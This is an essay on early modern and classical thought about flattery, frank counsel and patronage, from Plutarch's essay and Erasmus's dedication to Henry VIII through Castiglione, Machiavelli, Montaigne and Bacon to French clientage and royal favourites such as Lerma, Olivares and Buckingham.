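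Plutarch addressed his essay on how to tell a flatterer from a friend to Philopappus, a descendant of the kings of Commagene, a small kingdom on the upper Euphrates that Rome had annexed. In the introduction to his translation, *Quomodo adulator ab amico internoscatur* (1927), Frank Cole Babbitt describes Philopappus as a patron of the arts who once gave a great dinner that Plutarch attended, and infers that he may well have needed the warning about flatterers. Plutarch was a landowner from a small Greek town, so the friend of lower rank was giving the advice.

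### Plutarch's tests

Plutarch begins with self-love. Each man is his own first and greatest flatterer, he says, and welcomes anyone who confirms his good opinion of himself. Plutarch thinks the dangerous flatterer is the sober, serious man who wants a share in the great man's secrets, not the sponger, whom anyone can recognise. One such sponger, a hanger-on of the tyrant Alexander of Pherae, was asked how his master had died and answered, "Through his side into my belly." Tarquin learned who his friends were only after he had lost his throne, and Plutarch compares such a late discovery to testing a poison by tasting it.

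Friends also give praise, pleasure and help, so none of these proves that someone is a flatterer. Friends and flatterers differ in their purpose. A perfumer wants only a pleasant smell, whereas a doctor may use a sweet-smelling drug to heal. Since nobody can see another man's purpose, Plutarch looks for behaviour that a flatterer cannot keep up.

Plutarch starts with steadiness of character. A friend has settled tastes, while a flatterer adopts those of whoever he is with. When Dionysius, the ruler of Syracuse, took up philosophy during a visit by Plato, so many courtiers drew geometrical figures that the palace filled with dust. They went back to drinking when Plato fell out of favour. Plutarch also cites the Athenian politician Alcibiades, who took cold baths in Sparta, drank and fought in Thrace, and lived in luxury with a Persian governor.

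Plutarch suggests that a great man test a companion for flattery by condemning something he used to praise and seeing whether the companion follows. If the great man talks of retiring from politics, a flatterer says they should have escaped the noise long ago. If he then changes his mind, the flatterer calls retirement pleasant but inglorious. Plutarch says he does not need a friend who changes when he does, because his shadow does that better.

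This test would expose a careless flatterer, but one who suspected a trap would argue for a while before giving in. The test could also condemn an honest dependant who gave way out of politeness, or because he thought a great man's retirement was none of his business. And it requires the great man to lie to his friends, who would have good reason to keep their opinions to themselves if they found out.

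Plutarch tells the listener to test praise by asking whether he is ashamed of what he is praised for, and whether the people praising him also praise the same conduct in others. He warns that flatterers rename vices, calling cruelty a hatred of wickedness and meanness thrift. Some flatter by asking for advice. King Mithridates fancied himself a surgeon, and several of his friends flattered him by letting him cut and cauterise them. If a man proud of his style suspects that someone has asked him to correct a speech only to please him, Plutarch advises proposing absurd corrections to see whether the other man accepts them. He also repeats the philosopher Carneades' remark that the sons of kings learn nothing properly except riding, because their teachers praise them and their wrestling partners fall over on purpose, but a horse throws anyone who rides badly.

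Another test is which part of the soul the speaker appeals to. Plutarch divides the soul into a reasoning part and an emotional one. A friend speaks to reason, while a flatterer encourages whatever passion is strongest: "Are you angry? Punish then. Do you crave a thing? Then buy it." Since an angry man is in no state to notice who is feeding his anger, Plutarch advises watching how people behave over small things. If a man has eaten too much and thinks of missing his bath and his dinner, a friend tells him to be careful, while a flatterer takes him to the baths and orders some new dish. If he has promised someone a loan and wants to get out of it, a flatterer reminds him how many mouths he has to feed.

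This is Plutarch's best test, because a flatterer could pass it only by giving good advice, which does a great man little harm even when the motives are bad. But a patient flatterer could still give sensible advice about baths and loans to win trust for something larger. The test also requires the great man to know which of his own wishes are greedy or cowardly, and Plutarch began by saying that self-love makes people bad judges of themselves.

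### Sham frankness and showy favours

Clever flatterers know that people expect frankness from a friend, so they offer some of it. They are harsh to their own servants and relatives, to gain a reputation for severity, and criticise the great man about trifles. Plutarch compares such a man to a trainer who lets an athlete get drunk and then scolds him about his oil flask. One of the Ptolemies, the kings of Egypt, liked to pass for a scholar. His courtiers would argue with him until midnight about an obscure word, but none of them objected to his cruelty.

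Other flatterers use criticism to give pleasure. Plutarch tells of a senator who announced to the emperor Tiberius that free men ought to speak openly. Once the senate had fallen silent, he accused Tiberius of neglecting his health by working so hard for everyone else. A man named Himerius used to scold a rich Athenian miser for his extravagance. Mark Antony's friends told him that he was treating Cleopatra coldly, although he was besotted with her.

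A great man should therefore ask whether a criticism concerns something serious that he would rather not hear about. This test would expose everyone in these stories, but not a courtier who makes a serious criticism because it suits him, for example by attacking a rival's policy. Plutarch partly addresses this case by advising the great man to watch how a man treats his other friends. A flatterer drives them away, like a bad painter of cockerels who told his boy to keep real ones away from the picture. Medius, a courtier of Alexander the Great, taught others to slander boldly, since the wound might heal but would leave a scar. Plutarch blames such slanders for Alexander's killing of Callisthenes, Parmenio and Philotas.

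The last test concerns favours. A flatterer agrees to a request before hearing it, whereas a friend says he will help if he can and if the thing is possible. A flatterer rushes about and afterwards lists his journeys and the enemies he made. The philosopher Arcesilaus, visiting a friend who was poor and ill, straightened his pillow and secretly left twenty drachmas under it. A flatterer avoids hard or dangerous work but will do anything disreputable, which a friend refuses to do. The Athenian general Phocion told Antipater, the regent of Macedon, that he could not be both his friend and his flatterer.

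Plutarch says that one may bear witness for a friend but not join him in fraud, yet an example he gives shortly before breaks this rule. Lacydes, a friend of Arcesilaus, was supporting a man on trial. When the prosecutor demanded a ring that was the main evidence, the accused dropped it and Lacydes covered it with his foot. The jury acquitted the man, and Plutarch admires Lacydes for never mentioning what he had done.

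The test of favours is also unfair to poorer friends. Arcesilaus could help in secret because he had money to give. Most clients could offer only their attendance, which was useful to a patron because other people saw it. Custom expected a client to hurry up to greet his patron and to keep asking for something to do, yet Plutarch lists both habits as signs of a flatterer.

### How to tell a great man he is wrong

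Plutarch spends the rest of the essay advising the friend who has to speak frankly. This friend should leave out his own grievances, because people hear them as anger rather than goodwill. Plutarch's example is Plato, who asked for an audience with Dionysius while out of favour and used it to plead for Aeschines, another philosopher, whom the ruler had ignored. Dionysius embraced Plato for this. The friend should also avoid mockery, never criticise over wine, and save his criticism for serious faults, which he should raise in private. He can soften it by including himself in the blame, praising something first, or suggesting a kinder motive than the real one, such as "you forgot" instead of "you acted unfairly". He should not leave while the other man is still hurt.

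A frank friend should also choose his time. Men need frankness most when they are successful, because misfortune already teaches them their mistakes. When the exiled statesman Demetrius of Phalerum saw the philosopher Crates coming, he expected a lecture, but Crates spoke kindly to him and cheered him up. Two companions of Perseus, the last king of Macedon, agreed with everything he said while he was winning. After the Romans defeated him, they listed all his errors, and he stabbed them both to death.

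In these rules Plutarch refers to five men whom rulers killed after they had spoken out, and he criticises how each of them spoke. Two companions of Perseus rebuked him when he was already beaten. Clitus contradicted Alexander in front of a crowd. Antiphon, when Dionysius asked him which bronze was best, named the bronze in the statues of two famous tyrant-killers. Aristomenes, the tutor of the young Ptolemy V, woke him when he fell asleep in front of ambassadors. The king's flatterers protested at the insult, and Ptolemy made Aristomenes drink poison.

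Antiphon was reckless, but it is hard to see what Aristomenes did wrong, since a king should not sleep through an embassy. Plutarch's rules reduce the danger of speaking frankly, but the speaker still bears all the danger that remains. Elsewhere in the essay, Plutarch says that Dion suffered at the court of Dionysius for showing his distress at the ruler's faults. Even one of Plutarch's gentler methods involved hurting someone, as when his teacher Ammonius noticed that some pupils had eaten too well and had a boy whipped for wanting vinegar with his dinner, so that the pupils would take the hint.

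Plutarch also says that frankness needs good character behind it, and quotes the Spartan commander Lysander. When a man from the small city of Megara spoke boldly among the allies, Lysander told him that his words needed a state to back them. Lysander himself was talking about power, and many dependants must have heard something similar.

### Erasmus's gift to Henry VIII

The Dutch scholar Erasmus translated the essay into Latin at Cambridge. According to Ledo's *Erasmus' Translations of Plutarch's Moralia and the Ascensian editio princeps* (2019), Erasmus wrote to Thomas More in July 1513 that he would finish it within a week. He dedicated it to Henry VIII, who was 22 and had just invaded France.

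In the dedicatory letter (number 272 in *De correspondentie van Desiderius Erasmus. Deel 2. Brieven 142-297*, 2004), Erasmus tells Henry that nobody needs frank friends more than a prince, who must watch over thousands and so needs many eyes. He lists rulers who had only one or two such friends. Alexander had Callisthenes, Dionysius had Dion and Plato, and Nero had Seneca, whose advice, Erasmus says, would have kept Nero on the throne longer. He adds that these kings perhaps could not bear a sincere friend. He says Henry has the most approachable nature imaginable. He does not mention that Callisthenes died as Alexander's prisoner, that Dionysius banished Dion, or that Nero ordered Seneca to kill himself.

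Cambridge University Library's description of its presentation copy, *De discrimine adulatorio et amici (MS Add.6858)*, suggests that Erasmus was probably warning Henry against councillors who flattered him and had urged war with France. This is plausible, since Erasmus hated war, but the letter mentions neither France nor war, and Henry could read it as a compliment.

Erasmus also wanted money. Ledo points out that he addressed each translation to a potential patron to earn more from them. He dedicated a companion piece, on how to profit from one's enemies, to Thomas Wolsey, and had to change the preface three times because Wolsey kept rising in rank before he could present it. According to Cambridge University Library, Henry at first forgot the translation Erasmus had given him, but later paid sixty angels for it. These gold coins were worth £20 in all, several years' wages for a labourer.

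In 1517 Erasmus sent the book again, with a letter (number 657 in *De correspondentie van Desiderius Erasmus. Deel 5. Brieven 594-841*, 2008). He supposes that war had left the king no time for reading. He encloses his *Education of a Christian Prince*, a book of advice to the future emperor Charles V, but says that Henry needs no such advice, because anyone who looks at him can form an idea of the perfect prince.

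This is flattery by Plutarch's standards. Erasmus had a defence, which he had used years earlier for a speech praising Charles's father. He argued that a writer can show a prince what he ought to be by praising him as if he were that already. Plutarch knew a similar argument from the philosopher Bion, who said that if praise made a field fertile, nobody would be wrong to praise it instead of digging. Plutarch replied that praise does a field no harm, but false praise ruins a man. Henry's later career supports Plutarch. He invaded France again, and in 1535 he had More beheaded, although More had tried to protect himself by refusing to say what he thought of the king's claim to be head of the Church.

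### Castiglione's courtier

Baldassare Castiglione, a soldier and diplomat who entered the service of the duke of Urbino in 1504, published his *Book of the Courtier* in Venice in 1528. In it he claims to report conversations on four evenings at Urbino, where the duke's guests try to describe a perfect courtier. For three books they talk mostly about arms, music, dress, jokes, women, and *sprezzatura*, the art of making difficult things look easy. When one guest says that the courtier should adapt himself in everything to please his prince, another replies that he has "painted us out a jolly flatterer", in Thomas Hoby's translation of 1561.

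In the fourth book another guest, Ottaviano Fregoso, tries to answer this charge. He says that dancing and music would be worthless if a courtier learned them only to please, but they win the prince's favour, and a courtier who has that favour can tell his master the truth without fear and turn him away from wrong. Princes badly need this because their enemies will not tell them the truth, and most of their friends are afraid to or hope to gain by keeping quiet. He adds that the courtier should mix his lessons with entertainment, as a doctor smears something sweet on the rim of a cup before giving a child bitter medicine. Ottaviano concludes that the courtier's purpose may be to become his prince's instructor, as Aristotle was to Alexander.

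Scholars disagree about how seriously to take this claim. Anglo (1983), in *The Courtier's Art*, calls it "an afterthought" and thinks that the courtier of the earlier books mainly wants to advance his career and charm women. Partridge (2008), in *Images of the Courtier in Elizabethan England*, takes it more seriously. She calls the dialogue novel because its speakers try to show that courtiers could contribute seriously to public affairs, when writers had usually treated the idea of a good courtier as a joke. Anglo is right that a reader could finish three of the four books without suspecting that the courtier had this duty. But Castiglione put the speech in the last book, where it changes the meaning of what came before, so he probably meant it.

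Ottaviano's plan in Castiglione's *Book of the Courtier* makes honesty less dangerous than it was for Plutarch's friends, because the courtier waits until the prince is fond of him before speaking frankly. If the prince proves incorrigible, Ottaviano says, the courtier should leave, as Plato left Dionysius. Leaving was easier for a nobleman with estates than for someone who lived on his salary. Castiglione himself was the pope's ambassador in Spain in 1527, when the troops of Charles V sacked Rome. Clement VII reproached him for giving no warning, and Castiglione answered that the pope's own shifting policy was to blame. Clement accepted this, but Castiglione was explaining a past disaster rather than giving advice.

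The courtier Ottaviano describes in Castiglione's *Book of the Courtier* behaves like a flatterer until he says something unwelcome, and until then the prince cannot tell the two apart. The courtier himself may not be sure which he is, since he can always find a reason to wait until his position is safer.

Later writers kept Castiglione's methods but dropped Ottaviano's purpose. Anglo describes Lorenzo Ducci's *Arte aulica* (1601), in which the courtier serves the prince to win his favour and seeks that favour for his own profit. Ducci allows him to invent merits for a prince who has none. He also says that princes love people who resemble them, because self-love is the root of all other loves, and that a courtier should therefore be warlike with a warlike prince and devout with a religious one. Plutarch had made the same observation as a warning to Philopappus, though his essay describes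 the flatterer's tricks in enough detail that a reader could have copied them.

### Machiavelli's chosen advisers

Niccolò Machiavelli wrote *The Prince* in 1513, the year Erasmus translated Plutarch for Henry. In chapter 23 he says that a prince can guard against flatterers only by letting people know that the truth does not offend him. But if everyone may tell him the truth, they stop respecting him. Machiavelli therefore advises him to choose a few wise men and let only them speak freely, and only on the subjects he raises. He should ask them about everything, listen patiently, then make up his own mind and stick to it. He should give the warmest reception to those who speak most freely, and be angry with anyone who hides the truth out of respect.

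Machiavelli's example of a ruler who handles advice badly is the emperor Maximilian. One of Maximilian's men said that the emperor consulted nobody and yet never got his way. Maximilian kept his plans secret until he began to carry them out, and when the people around him then objected, he dropped the plans.

Plutarch advises the speaker to be tactful, whereas Machiavelli advises the prince to let a few chosen men answer his questions frankly without fear of punishment. This serves the prince's own interest, because if he punished one adviser for honesty, the others would stop being honest with him. But nobody could hold him to his promise, and anyone else who knew of a danger he had not thought of had to stay silent or take the risk of speaking. Machiavelli was in this position himself. The Medici, who ruled Florence, had dismissed him in 1512 and tortured him the next year on suspicion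 of plotting against them. He offered them *The Prince* unasked, in the hope of a post, although his own rule justified them in ignoring unrequested advice.

A good flatterer could get himself chosen as an adviser, and Machiavelli admits that a prince who is not wise himself cannot be well advised. In the previous chapter he tells the prince to watch whether a minister thinks more of his own interests than of his master's. If the minister is loyal, the prince should make him so rich and honoured that he fears any change. These rewards give the minister reasons to be useful without making him sincere.

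Advisers of this kind need not be friends. Justus Lipsius, a Flemish scholar who wrote a handbook for rulers in 1589, thought that a prince could not trust in friendship. In a line borrowed from Pliny and quoted in Keller's *Painted Friends*, he wrote that only the name of friendship survives in a palace, "a worthless and empty shell". Pliny was describing earlier emperors to praise Trajan for bringing friendship back, but Lipsius applied the line to all courts.

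### The tyrant's favourites

Étienne de La Boétie, a French magistrate, had already argued that a tyrant's favourites cannot be his friends. He wrote his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* in his teens or early twenties, around 1550. In it he asks why whole nations obey one man whom they could ruin by withdrawing their support. Part of his answer is patronage. Five or six men have the tyrant's ear, six hundred profit under them, and six thousand under those, until millions depend on the tyrant indirectly.

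La Boétie thinks the favourites are worse off than the peasants they oppress. A peasant is left alone once he has done what he is told, but a favourite has to guess what his master wants, give up his own tastes for his master's, and watch his words, voice and eyes. La Boétie reminds his readers how Seneca died and retells the fable of the fox who noticed that many tracks led into the lion's den and none came out.

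La Boétie argues that friendship exists only between good people who respect each other and know each other's character well enough to trust it. Cruel and unjust men, he says, have accomplices instead. He adds that friendship needs equality, so a tyrant, who stands above everyone and has no companion, cannot have friends.

La Boétie's argument that a tyrant's cruelty rules out friendship is much stronger than his argument that friends must be equals, since a favourite who knows that his master kills friends has to fear him. The argument from equality would also rule out friendship with a just king, and La Boétie asserts it without proving it. Gaius Matius is a good counterexample. Cicero called Caesar a tyrant, but Caesar's friend Matius had refused his rewards and mourned him when it was dangerous to do so.

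### Montaigne on equals in will

Michel de Montaigne wrote his essay "Of Friendship", published in 1580, in memory of his closest friend, La Boétie. He argues that most human ties fall short of friendship. Fathers and sons, for example, are too unequal, because a father cannot tell his son all his secrets and a son cannot correct his father. In a true friendship, he writes, two souls mix so completely that neither man can find where they join. Asked why he had loved La Boétie, Montaigne could only answer, "Because it was he, because it was I."

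Montaigne did not require friends to have equal wealth. His model is Eudamidas, a poor man of Corinth who had two rich friends. In his will Eudamidas left one the duty of supporting his mother and the other the duty of finding his daughter a dowry. People laughed at the will, but the friends were delighted with it. One of them died five days later, and the other took over both duties and divided his fortune equally between his own daughter and Eudamidas's. Montaigne thinks that in such a friendship the giver receives the favour, because each friend wants above all to do the other good.

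Montaigne also defends Blossius, whom Cicero had condemned for saying that he would have burned the Capitol if Tiberius Gracchus had asked. Montaigne argues that Blossius could say this safely because he knew his friend's will as well as his own and knew that Gracchus would never ask. This is generous to Blossius, since Gracchus's policies led to bloodshed in Rome. If a dependant gave the same answer about his patron, an outsider could not tell whether it showed perfect trust or simple obedience.

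Montaigne says that fortune does well to produce one perfect friendship in three centuries, so a king who needs advice cannot rely on finding one. In ordinary friendships he tells people to ride "with bridle in hand". But in "Of Experience", the last of his essays, he describes a man who could tell a king the truth. This man should be content with what he has, so that he does not mind losing a promotion, and of middling rank, so that he can talk to all kinds of people. The king should give this freedom to only one man, because giving it to many would breed disrespect.

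Montaigne's solution is to choose a speaker who has less to lose and who would also have little reason to flatter. Such a man is hard to find, since people who want nothing from kings seldom go to court, and an ambitious man could pretend to want nothing. Montaigne thought he would have been good at the job himself. In 1590 he wrote to Henri IV that he had never accepted anything from the generosity of kings.

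### Bacon on superiors and inferiors

Francis Bacon, an English lawyer and later a minister of James I, reached almost the opposite conclusion. In his 1597 essay "Of Followers and Friends", he writes that there is "little friendship in the world, and least of all between equals". He says the friendship that does exist is between superior and inferior, "whose fortunes may comprehend the one the other". He means that the lesser man rises when the greater one does, whereas equals compete for the same offices. Bacon was then a follower of the Earl of Essex, whom he later helped to prosecute.

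In "Of Followers and Friends", Bacon warns against followers who cost too much, quarrel, boast, or carry secrets out of the house. But he advises a great man to consult a few friends, because onlookers often see more than the players, and "the vale best discovereth the hill". The weaker friend can therefore contribute a view of his superior that the superior cannot have.

Bacon and Montaigne are partly talking about different things, since Montaigne would have classed Bacon's followers with the friends to keep on a bridle. Bacon and La Boétie disagree about the facts, since Bacon thinks shared fortunes hold unequal friends together, whereas La Boétie thinks the power to destroy a friend drives them apart. Bacon's later essay "Of Friendship", which reached its final form in 1625, gives relevant examples. It says that kings value having someone to confide in so highly that they seek it "at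 the hazard of their own safety and greatness". Because a king stands so far above his subjects, he must raise one of them almost to his own level to have such a friend.

| Ruler and friend | What the ruler gave | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Sulla and Pompey | Great commands and the title "the Great" | Pompey defied him, saying that more people worship the rising sun than the setting one |
| Caesar and Decimus Brutus | A place in his will | Brutus coaxed him to the senate on the day of the murder and joined the killers |
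| Augustus and Agrippa | Marriage to his daughter Julia | Agrippa stayed loyal until his death |
| Tiberius and Sejanus | Control of Rome in his absence | The senate had Sejanus executed after a letter from Tiberius |
| Septimius Severus and Plautianus | Marriage of his son to Plautianus's daughter | The son had Plautianus killed |

Only Agrippa neither turned against his ruler nor fell from power. Even so, Bacon reports that Maecenas told Augustus he had raised Agrippa so high that the emperor must either marry him to Julia or kill him. The list mostly supports La Boétie on what happens to favourites, though it also shows that favourites could endanger their rulers. It does not support him on the rulers' feelings, since Bacon observes that these were hard-headed men with wives, sons and nephews who still felt the lack of a friend. His examples cannot show how often such friendships failed,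 because historians paid most attention to favourites who came to a bad end.

Like Plutarch, Bacon says that no one flatters a man as much as he flatters himself, and that the best remedy is a friend's freedom to speak. His advice in "Of Counsel" (1612) is more practical. A king should not reveal his own opinion when he puts a question to his council, or the councillors will "sing him a song of placebo", that is, tell him what he likes to hear. The king should consult lesser men in private, where they are freer, and great men together, where they are more respectful. He should also read, because books "will speak plain when counsellors blanch".

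A king who followed this advice and hid his opinion would make honesty less risky, because his councillors couldn't tell which answer would annoy him. He would also make flattery harder, without having to judge anyone's character or set traps for his friends. The method works only until the councillors learn to guess what he thinks. James I would have been easier to guess than most kings, because he had already published his opinions on kingship, witchcraft and tobacco.

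## Careers and letters at early modern courts

Most readers of advice books for courtiers never advised a king, but attached themselves to a great nobleman or a minister who could find them a command, an office or a pension. Historians have studied these ties most closely in France, where hundreds of letters between nobles and their followers survive.

### How French nobles wrote to their patrons

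*Patronage im frühneuzeitlichen Frankreich* (Schilling 2018) describes letters in which nobles made the difference in rank plain with pairs of words such as *maître* (master) and *serviteur* (servant). They were much vaguer about what they exchanged. They wrote of love, friendship, devotion and humble service but hardly ever of interest, a word that nearly always carried blame. Any advantage they mentioned was the patron's or the public's.

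Courtiers also called a patron a friend, as Romans had. In *Aristocratic Experience and the Origins of Modern Culture*, Dewald (1993) finds that writers used "friend" for protectors throughout the seventeenth century. Antoine Furetière's dictionary, compiled late in that century, defined a friend as someone who feels affection for a person and obtains or wishes for him all sorts of advantages. Nicolas Faret, who wrote a guide for courtiers, thought that a newcomer's hardest task was to choose a faithful and experienced friend who could explain which factions were in favour.

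Schilling thinks this vagueness made patronage attractive. Two men could trust each other without revealing what they felt or settling what each owed. If a patron obtained an office for a client, neither had to say when or how the client would repay him. The patron took a risk too, because the client might turn out to be useless.

The same vagueness made the language of friendship easy to adopt. The satirist La Bruyère observed that a new minister gained many friends and relatives overnight. Some reminded him that they had studied together or been neighbours, while others searched their family trees as far back as a great-great-grandfather to find a connection.

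### Mousnier's faithful servants

Historians disagree about how literally to take such professions of love. Mousnier, in *Les fidélités et les clientèles en France*, distinguished clientage from what he called fidelity. In clientage, a man exchanged services for protection and could decently move to another patron. In fidelity, a man gave himself to a master for life, took on his opinions and quarrels, and was ready to die for him. The master owed him protection, affection and complete confidence. A spoken promise was enough to create this tie, without a ceremony or contract, but breaking it was a disgrace.

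Mousnier's best example is François de Bassompierre, a young nobleman from Lorraine who meant to visit the French and Spanish courts before choosing a king to serve. On 12 March 1599 he told Henri IV that he was so charmed that he would look no further and serve him until death. Henri embraced him and said Bassompierre could not have found a master who would love him more or do more for his career. Bassompierre counted himself a Frenchman from that day. He wrote this account in the Bastille, where Cardinal Richelieu, the chief minister of Henri's son, imprisoned him for twelve years. He therefore had reason to remember Henri as an ideal master.

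In 1627 Richelieu wanted to recruit Pontis, a lieutenant in the king's guards. Richelieu's agent explained that the cardinal wanted officers who belonged to him "without exception and without reserve". Pontis answered that Richelieu would be the first to call him unfaithful if he left the king so soon after the king had given him the post. Mousnier points out that Pontis appealed to gratitude and never mentioned his duty as a subject or his duty to the state.

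Another nobleman, Montrésor, did leave his master, the king's brother Gaston of Orléans, and wrote a long defence of his decision. He said that he had followed Gaston into exile and danger, but that Gaston had repeatedly abandoned him and failed to provide for his safety in a 1637 treaty with the king. Montrésor therefore considered himself released from his obligations to Gaston.

These memoirs are good evidence that nobles thought a follower should be loyal, since Montrésor would not otherwise have needed an excuse, but they are weaker evidence of how followers usually behaved. Mousnier also sometimes reads too much into them. In 1623 Robert Arnauld d'Andilly, defending the finance minister Schomberg against a charge of embezzlement, said that he would have left Schomberg if the charge were true, because he belonged to the king. Mousnier concludes that if Arnauld had belonged to Schomberg,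 he would have stayed and helped him steal. Arnauld did not say this, and a follower could be devoted to his master but still refuse to steal for him.

### Brokers and changes of side

The American historian Sharon Kettering did not believe that faithful servants could be separated from clients. In her collected essays, *Patronage in Sixteenth- and Seventeenth-Century France* (2002), she defines patronage much as Saller does for Rome, as an exchange between unequals, though she accepts that patron and client might also be fond of each other. She also drew attention to brokers, who used their own connections to obtain favours for others, as Cicero did with his letters of recommendation. Ministers in Paris relied on provincial brokers, who had followers of their own and might serve more than one patron.

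Plenty of evidence shows that clients changed sides. Michel de L'Hospital became chancellor of France in 1560 because he was a client of the Guise family, but he soon fell out with them over how to treat Protestants. Richelieu owed his start at court to Marie de' Medici, the king's mother, and later brought about her exile. Even Pontis, Mousnier's model of loyalty, recalled that in 1642 Louis XIII asked why nearly all the captains he had made were leaving him, including one who had gone to Richelieu.

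Kristen Neuschel went further than Kettering in *Word of Honor* (1989), a study of nobles who followed the prince of Condé, a Protestant leader in the civil wars of the 1560s. She found that they did not behave like clients, and she questioned whether clientage existed. Reviewing Kettering's essays, Carroll (2003) offers the simpler explanation that these men were Condé's friends, kinsmen and allies and regarded him as the first among equals. He repeats a story that the duke of La Rochefoucauld brought 1,500 nobles to the siege of La Rochelle in 1628 and told the king they were all his relatives. Carroll doubts that Richelieu knew many of his clients by sight.

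According to Carroll, most historians now accept Kettering's account. It fits officials and provincial notables well, but it gives too little weight to the feelings that Dewald found in nobles' memoirs. Bassompierre said that the constable of France, the head of the army, "could not live without seeing me" and thought only of advancing him. Another noble complained that Condé's great-grandson had taken a sudden liking to a boy among his followers and made the boy's fortune. In such cases patrons granted favours out of affection. But a client who owed his career to a patron's affection had no claim on him once it passed.

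Few nobles put their promises in writing. In some surviving pledges, they swore to follow a great lord against all enemies except the king. This exception protected the king less than it seems to, because rebels usually claimed to be rescuing him from wicked advisers, as Condé did in 1562.

### Lerma and Calderón

Under a king who disliked the work of government, one courtier could control nearly all the patronage in the kingdom. The Spanish called such a favourite a *privado* or *valido*. When Philip III became king in 1598, he handed much of the government to Francisco de Sandoval y Rojas, whom he soon made duke of Lerma. Lerma placed relatives and followers in the main offices and grew extremely rich. In 1612 Philip ordered his councils to obey Lerma's instructions as if they came from the king.

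Lerma lost his position in 1618, when his son, the duke of Uceda, joined his enemies and replaced him. Lerma had foreseen trouble and persuaded the pope to make him a cardinal, which put him beyond the reach of the ordinary courts. According to a popular verse, the greatest thief in Spain had dressed in red to avoid hanging. After Philip died in 1621, the new government reclaimed much of Lerma's money, but he died a natural death in 1625.

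Lerma's follower Rodrigo Calderón had no such protection. Calderón, a soldier's son born in Antwerp, entered Lerma's household as a page. He became a secretary in the king's chamber, where he handled many petitions, and eventually marquis of Siete Iglesias. He quickly made enemies, who found him safer to attack than Lerma. Officers arrested him in 1619, and his judges had him tortured. They cleared him of the rumoured poisoning of the queen but convicted him of having a man murdered. Philip IV's new ministers wanted to show that they had broken with the old regime, and in October 1621 an executioner cut Calderón's throat in the main square of Madrid. He died so calmly that many who had hated him pitied him, and Spaniards still describe a proud person as "prouder than Don Rodrigo on the gallows".

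*Meddling with Royal Hearts* (Patiño-Loira 2017) describes a board game about seeking advancement at court, which Alonso de Barros published in 1587. A player who landed on the square for the death of his protector had to begin again. Calderón was left worse off than a player starting again, because the people he had offended on Lerma's behalf still held it against him after Lerma had gone.

### Whether a king may have a friend

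Spanish writers argued about whether a king should have a favourite. The friar Pedro Maldonado, writing under Lerma, thought he should. He argued that everyone accepts that a private person may have a special friend, and that a king has the same human nature, so nobody should deny a friend to his "afflicted heart". Maldonado said that love gave king and favourite a certain equality. He noted that Christ chose Peter to govern his Church, but that John was the disciple he privately loved. Critics reminded him of Álvaro de Luna, the favourite of a fifteenth-century king of Castile, who had died on the scaffold. Maldonado replied that friendship was still part of human nature.

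Other defenders of favourites described a relationship much less like friendship. Matteo Renzi, a chaplain writing in 1622, advised the favourite to study the king as a physician studies a patient, working out hidden moods from outward signs. Enrique de Mendoza, another friar, dedicated his book to Philip IV's favourite Olivares in 1626 and joked that a *privado* (favourite) was a man *privado* (deprived) of his own will and tastes. Plutarch had treated changing one's tastes to suit a great man as the mark of a flatterer, but Mendoza thought it was part of a favourite's job.

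Vicente Mut, a soldier from Mallorca, made the frankest defence in 1640. He said that a prince was safer with a friend than with a favourite chosen for merit, because the deserving man would work for the common good and the friend for the prince. Most critics of favourites feared that kind of loyalty. Unlike a private man's friend, a king's friend received offices, lands and taxes that belonged to the public. Maldonado answered that a good king never wants anything that harms his kingdom, but this assumes the problem away.

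James I used Maldonado's example of St John to defend his own favourite, George Villiers, later duke of Buckingham. He reportedly told his council in 1617 that Christ had his John and he had his George. Perry, in *Literature and Favoritism in Early Modern England*, examines a similar defence in *The Faithful Friends*, an anonymous play probably from the 1620s. A character called Marius says that criticising the king's choice of friend means doubting the king's wisdom, and that a king should have the freedom the law allows "to every private man". Perry notes that these arguments conflict, since the first treats the choice as an act of government and the second as a private matter. Marius also cites Lerma as a respectable precedent, though this would not have helped a favourite's case in England. In the only surviving manuscript, someone marked the speech for deletion.

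### Olivares and Buckingham

Gaspar de Guzmán, count of Olivares, began Philip IV's reign in 1621 by attending to the king's person while his uncle, Baltasar de Zúñiga, handled state business. A hostile courtier said that Olivares cared only about dressing and undressing the king. When Zúñiga died the next year, Olivares took over state business as well, and he governed Spain for two decades. He gained a dukedom, but he worked hard and was less greedy than Lerma. He lost his position in January 1643, after Catalonia and Portugal had rebelled and the war with France was going badly. Critics accused him of having hidden things from Philip. In the *Nicandro*, a defence that appeared that year, he replied that this was absurd, because nobody knew him better than the king he had lived with so closely. Philip still sent him further from Madrid, and he died in 1645.

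Buckingham was a younger son of a minor knight. He met James in 1614, when he was about 22, and rose from cupbearer to lord admiral in five years. In 1623 James made him the only duke in England outside the royal family. His mother became a countess, and two of his brothers became peers. Unlike most favourites, he kept his place when the king died in 1625, because he had made friends with James's heir, Charles.

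Buckingham then led or organised several military disasters. In 1626 the House of Commons tried to remove him by impeachment, and Sir John Eliot compared him to Sejanus, the favourite of the emperor Tiberius. Charles took this to mean that he was Tiberius, briefly imprisoned Eliot and dissolved Parliament to save his friend. In August 1628 John Felton, an army officer who was owed pay and had been refused promotion, stabbed Buckingham to death in Portsmouth, and people in London drank Felton's health.

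Perry warns that English writers already had a stock picture of the favourite before Buckingham came to court. He was a cowardly upstart who danced well and used poison and sorcery. They applied this picture in turn to the Earl of Leicester under Elizabeth, to James's earlier favourite Somerset, and to Buckingham. People in Madrid also said that Olivares had bewitched the king. Such stories are poor evidence about any one favourite, but better evidence that subjects could not understand why the king had chosen him and resented having to go through him.

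### Bacon and the Earl of Essex

In the early 1590s Francis Bacon was a clever lawyer with good family connections and large debts. Robert Devereux, Earl of Essex, was Queen Elizabeth's favourite. Essex pressed her to make Bacon attorney general and then solicitor general, but she refused both times. In 1595 Essex insisted on compensating Bacon with a piece of land, which Bacon later sold for £1,800.

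Bacon describes the conversation in his *Apology*, an open letter of 1604. He told Essex that people in France called the duke of Guise the country's greatest moneylender, because he had turned his whole estate into obligations, and warned that Essex would find "many bad debtors" if he did the same. When Essex insisted, Bacon said he must become Essex's vassal for the land. But the law always required a man doing homage to reserve the faith he owed to the king and his other lords, so Bacon told Essex, "I can be no more yours than I was." The French nobles who pledged themselves to a lord against all others had also made an exception for the king.

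Bacon wrote this after Essex's death, when he needed to justify himself, so he may have embellished the conversation. But he had expressed the same reservation in earlier letters to Essex. In one, probably from 1595, he compares himself to common land, of which a lord may lawfully enclose only a part, and promises Essex that part. In July 1600 he wrote that he loved few people better than Essex, but loved the queen's service and the good of his country more. Essex therefore knew from these letters that Bacon's loyalty to him had limits.

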